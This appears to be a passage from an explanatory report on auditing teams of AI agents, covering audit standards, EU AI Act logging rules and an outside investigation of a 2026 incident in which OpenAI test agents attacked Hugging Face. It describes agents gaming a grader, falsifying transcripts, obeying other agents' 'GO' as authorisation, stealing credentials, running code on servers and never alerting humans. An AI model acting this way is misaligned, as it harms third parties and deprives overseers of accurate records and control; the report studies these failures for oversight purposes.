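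The auditor follows the PCAOB's standard AS 2201, which requires an adverse opinion if there is even one material weakness. A material weakness is a flaw in the controls that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts will be neither prevented nor detected. If the reviewer agent approves almost everything and nothing else would catch a large false invoice, that may well be a material weakness.

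AS 2201 also reduces the work of auditing a fully automated control. Once the auditor has tested the control, later audits can rely on evidence that the program has not changed and that the company properly restricts changes to it. This suits a program that compares bank accounts with the supplier register, but not a reviewer agent whose model may change without notice.

US independence rules also limit who can do the audit. A firm generally can't design a client's financial information systems and then audit its accounts, so a firm that built the payment agents probably couldn't also do the audit.

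These duties concern the accuracy of the accounts. They don't require an auditor to find out whether agents copied one another's cheats or treated small suppliers badly, unless that conduct could lead to a material error. A private company may not have to undergo such an audit.

**The EU AI Act** has duties that apply more directly to agents, but most of them are not yet in force. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and users of these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed the high-risk rules. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists automatic logging among the postponed duties.

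Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Systems already in use by the date that applies to them are exempt until their design changes significantly.

Even after those dates, the logging rules probably won't apply to the accounts-payable team. The high-risk uses, as summarised by the National Law Review, include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but not paying suppliers. Using a system only inside the company does not exempt it, however. The rules would cover a team of agents that screened job applicants, or one that decided which workers to dismiss, as the shop agent Luna did, if it operated in the EU.

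The logging duty would be of limited help to an auditor in any case. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that Article 12 does not require tamper-evident logs. A company that kept logs for only six months could also have deleted January's before an auditor examined the full year.

Standards and voluntary schemes fill some of the gaps. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems. Ghanem and Al-Bander find that it covers the certifier's impartiality but not shared technology or the integrity of evidence. A certificate would show that the company has procedures for managing AI, but not that a particular team paid the right people. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the pledge does not cover companies that only use their models.

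Audit regulators have said more about auditors' own use of AI. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that the UK's Financial Reporting Council reviewed the six largest audit firms and found that none formally monitored how automated tools affected audit quality. The PCAOB has stressed that people must keep supervising the output of generative AI. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, neither regulator requires a firm to disclose whether its AI uses the same model as the client's.

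### Can an AI do the audit, and who should sign it?

An AI auditor's main advantage is that it can review far more material than a person can. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. At one minute each, a person would need more than 150,000 hours to read them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

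But Claude was reviewing Claude, so the search scores 0 for technology, and Anthropic ran it on its own records. The search found all four known incidents, but this is weak evidence that it would catch others. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the people who designed this one knew what the four looked like. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), Claude also reviews the company's assessment of the risks from its models. This review may expose errors in the argument, but it is not an outside opinion.

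Human auditors don't share a model with the team, but they may be friends with the people they audit, as the criticism of METR shows. An AI auditor avoids that problem, but someone at the company may control its instructions or supply the files it reads. The plan to have an AI read every trace while people check a sample is therefore safer if the AI comes from a different vendor and the outside auditor controls it.

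Ghanem and Al-Bander would let AI gather evidence in any audit, but only a named person with the authority to withhold the opinion could issue it. In UK financial audits, the senior auditor similarly signs in their own name, and US firms have to disclose who led the audit of a listed company. A named auditor can lose a licence or be sued, so they have a reason to question a convenient result.

Requiring a signature does not in itself uncover errors, though. Somebody who can't read 10,000 traces might sign whatever the AI concludes, which would give the company a person to blame without improving the audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander's model does not test whether a signatory helps.

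The signature is worth more if the signatory has personally redone a random sample of the checks, and if the report gives the AI auditor's catch rate and false-positive rate. The signatory also needs to be able to refuse to sign without being replaced. The law helps financial auditors because a US-listed company can't file a complete annual report without an audit opinion. An auditor who examines agents' conduct under a private contract has no such leverage unless an insurer, lender or large customer makes the signed opinion a condition of doing business.

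## What happened when outsiders investigated a large group of interacting agents?

The largest investigation of interacting agents so far also depended on the company's consent. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI then let three outside researchers study the agents' messages and transcripts. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had shared an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

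OpenAI had meant to keep each of these agents isolated from the others, and nobody had set them up as a team. The case is still relevant to the accounts-payable team because the agents organised themselves in similar ways. With no person involved, they assigned work, passed parts of it on, named owners for shared resources and vetoed one another's proposals.

### From an impossible test to an attack

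The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a program through one specified flaw. An agent shows success by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents starting on July 7. It switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

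Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. On the evening of July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task noticed that other agents were using the same internal software store. It left a request for help there and later took the name PHASEONE10841. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages.

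The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag without doing the task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a grader to check their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained that way, so they looked for ways to deceive the grader. Some of them thought Hugging Face might hold information about it. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents combined stolen access with previously unknown security flaws to run commands on the company's servers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part.

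Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about 01:30 on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. The whole effort was unnecessary even for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test never checked the transcripts, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and received full marks.

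### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the first message, another agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes, and the new agent became the main coordinator of the cheating projects. Wijk and colleagues estimate it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% on July 11, when other agents took the lead in the attack.

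Agents often passed parts of their assignments to other agents. In a random sample of 30 runs, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could be from about 15% to 50%. Still, an auditor who read only the coordinator's messages would have missed much of its influence.

A delegation chain in the accounts-payable team should lead back to the finance director, but in this incident the chains led back to an agent that nobody had authorised to direct others. OpenAI instructed each agent to use only the specified flaw, but agents sometimes treated a message from another agent as permission to do something else. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary of its findings, describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. After another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline,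 the first agent went ahead, calling the message an "authorization".

Vetoes worked in some cases. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and invited the others to consent or object. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. Another agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and proceeded when none came. Without exact times, the log would have shown only that nobody opposed the plan.

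On July 13, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name, the agents began signing important messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature. Even a valid signature only linked a message to whoever had published the key and did not give that agent any authority.

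### Three visits to OpenAI

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and interviewed nine of its researchers. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free API credits to analyse the data with its models. They could request records but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the research model that had led the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

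OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning to be published, whereas the investigators' private report contained more than 100. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from exceptions they note, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. They stand by those conclusions, but admit that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions.

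OpenAI originally planned a single visit, but it invited the investigators back twice as they raised doubts about the data.

| Visit | Main records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 30–31 | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 board entries, then about 200 more transcripts and the full 1.2 million entries | Too little time and too many gaps for confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so transcripts and 1.2 million entries | Evidence that most of the relevant transcripts were missing |
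| August 15–16 | About 1,300 transcripts in all | A nearly complete set, and several new findings |

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files, which the agents had to split up to post. When reassembled, the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

The investigators used the board to test whether the transcripts were complete, much as an auditor would use a bank's list of transfers. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. During the second visit, 15 of these messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack. It estimated that the transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion, covered roughly 30% of the activity.

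For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search for any ExploitGym transcript that mentioned the board. The investigators then found the exact action behind 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages and failed to identify the writer of only one. One failure in 100 suggests that agents missing from the dataset wrote fewer than about 5% of the messages.

The larger dataset changed the investigators' conclusions as well as filling gaps. Until the third visit, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, but it was part of the names of the board's founder and its main coordinator. They also discovered that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If the inquiry had ended on July 31 as planned, its report would have contained neither finding.

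### What the records left out

Even the final dataset had gaps. Agents also communicated through other parts of the software store and through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the store, a figure that Wijk and colleagues find plausible but did not check carefully. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, often because its computing environment had reset. The investigators believe they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

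OpenAI copied the board on July 20, a day after agents gained administrator access to the systems that hosted it. Those agents could have edited or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that they did, since they saw several failed attempts to delete messages and no successful ones, but they had no transcripts from July 19.

The transcripts also did not record when each action happened, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had checked the clock. When they hid a known time and tried to estimate it from the others, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. When clock readings are sparse, an auditor could not safely rely on such estimates to tell whether an approval came before a payment.

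Many questions were outside the agreed scope:

- how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern
- the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems
- whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate
- how well OpenAI had investigated the incident and what it planned to fix

The last two matter most to an auditor, who would normally test a company's controls. Wijk and colleagues investigated what the agents did, so their report gives no assurance about OpenAI's controls.

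### AI agents did most of the analysis

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so three people could not read them in six days. The investigators gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. People checked selected passages but had to accept much of the rest.

These analysis agents were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive.

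GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The inquiry would therefore score 0 for technology on Ghanem and Al-Bander's independence scale, even though its human members came from outside. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the analysis agents had lied but are not confident they would have noticed a lie. They also think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. A model from another developer would have been a useful check on at least a sample of the findings.

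The message count is therefore more reliable than the findings about why agents joined the attack. The investigators could check the count against the board itself, but the motives come from labels that GPT-5.6 Sol assigned to 100 transcripts, and nobody had time to inspect those labels carefully.

### Falsified transcripts

Parts of at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, did not match what had really happened. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents' written reasoning about this was always aimed at the automated grader they expected, not at human readers.

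The true figure is probably higher, because the search missed some cases that the investigators already knew about and was least likely to find careful falsifications. Wijk and colleagues looked for more ambitious examples and found none. They argue that such a large step up would have left some intermediate attempts behind. That argument is reasonable, but it cannot rule out a few successful attempts.

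These entries were already false when the software stored them, so a tamper-evident log would not have solved this problem. Hugging Face's server logs offer a better check on what an agent did there, because the agents would have had to alter those logs separately.

OpenAI's technical report appears to contradict Wijk and colleagues, who found false entries in the transcripts that OpenAI had given them. The report states that none of the observed attempts at this kind of manipulation affected the logs that the company's graders or monitors ultimately see. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use different records from those transcripts, but an auditor would need OpenAI to explain which records they use. The two reports came out on the same day, and the investigators had not seen OpenAI's beforehand.

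### Did any agent warn a human?

No agent in the transcripts tried to warn a person. A search of all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered it. One agent decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Others noted that they had no way to reach anyone, but did not look for one. An agent that found a private key in a log called for urgent containment, but it posted the call on the message board.

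Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts seldom changed what they did. One agent reasoned that it should continue, even though the attack was out of scope, because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

The test gave agents no obvious channel for reporting misconduct, and the results show that an auditor can't expect agents to improvise one. The accounts-payable company should therefore tell its agents how to reach a person outside the team. The results don't show how agents would behave if they had such a channel.

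### OpenAI's account of the incident

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's technical report is 37 pages long and the outside investigators' report is 91. OpenAI's report covers the company's own response, which the outside investigators had agreed not to examine, and shows that people had several chances to intervene.

Agents had begun leaving one another messages during training in May, and an internal team noticed some of this late that month. On June 27, a security alert led staff to agents that were using the software store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after heavy agent activity crashed the store, responders found that agents had gained administrator access. The leaders handling the incident had not understood the board's significance. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the board, and resumed testing on July 7. The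 first new messages appeared the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on these missed signals, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) treats them as failures of monitoring and governance. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing them. It hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but the public still has only OpenAI's account of its internal decisions.

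The two reports also differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions to the test, though it also describes the agents' preoccupation with the grader. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most agents mainly wanted information about the grader. In their sample of 100 agents that joined at the peak, this was the main motive for about 60%, while about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. These classifications are uncertain, and the two motives often overlapped. The agents' motives matter for prevention because hiding the answers would not have stopped agents that already had the correct flag.

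OpenAI also gives more prominence to agents that refused to take part. It quotes several that called the attack unethical or decided to stay out, but does not say how many refused. Refusals were probably rare, since over 90% of the agents already on the board joined in.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had improved that monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so this is encouraging but not a fair test of how the monitoring would handle a new kind of incident. The outside investigators did not test the claim.

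### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, five days before OpenAI disclosed its involvement. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It first tried to analyse them with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

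The server logs showed which machines the agents had entered, which credentials they had taken, and that the attack involved a swarm of automated systems. But Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible or who was running it, and it could not learn from the logs about the message board or the test that had started the attack. The agents' transcripts alone would also have been a poor basis for assessing the damage to Hugging Face.

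The two companies connected their cases by comparing records. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. The same outside account and OpenAI server address also appeared in both investigations. The accounts-payable auditor could make a similar connection if a supplier complained about a payment that the team had logged as routine.

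### How serious was the incident?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" in its summary, but its technical report describes an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Fortune (2026) describes it as "the first significant autonomous AI hack", but Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that 17,600 recorded actions "do not make a rogue AI". Dubach wants readers to separate what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed and what Hugging Face confirmed.

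OODA Loop's *What Happened* is more critical. It stresses that the message board first appeared while OpenAI was training models, not during a cybersecurity test, and that the company kept training them on that basis. OpenAI's own findings support much of this criticism. The company reports that serious unauthorised communication increased during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels.

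The attack's scale may well have depended on unusual conditions, including very large budgets and missing safeguards. The unauthorised cooperation is harder to dismiss as an outlier, because it had been going on for about two months. Although the agents were mainly trying to pass a test, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents on an accounts-payable team could likewise lose a company a great deal of money while only trying to meet a target.

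### What made the inquiry possible?

OpenAI was under pressure to explain itself when it agreed to the outside investigation on July 29. Five days earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported that AI executives were demanding more details. The investigators also had several advantages that an auditor of the accounts-payable team would probably lack.

| What the investigators had | What a routine audit might lack |
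|---|---|
| A known incident, with dates to search | Any sign that something had gone wrong |
| One board that held most of the agents' messages | A central record, if agents also use email and shared files |
| Transcripts with the agents' full reasoning | The full reasoning, if the model's vendor withholds it |
| A victim that had investigated its own servers | A complaint, if the only outsider affected is a supplier who was overpaid |
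| Nine researchers who were already studying the incident | Employees who know what the agents have been doing |
| Two further visits and much more data | Time and permission to return when the first records prove incomplete |
| $400,000 in credits, higher usage limits and a model without the filters that had blocked some of the analysis | A similar budget and suitable tools |

The credits work out at about $300 per transcript. Payment traces would be far shorter and cheaper to analyse, so the budget would probably be a smaller obstacle than the lack of a known incident. Wijk and colleagues could ask for every transcript that mentioned a particular board, but an auditor looking at an ordinary month of payments would first have to discover that such a board existed.
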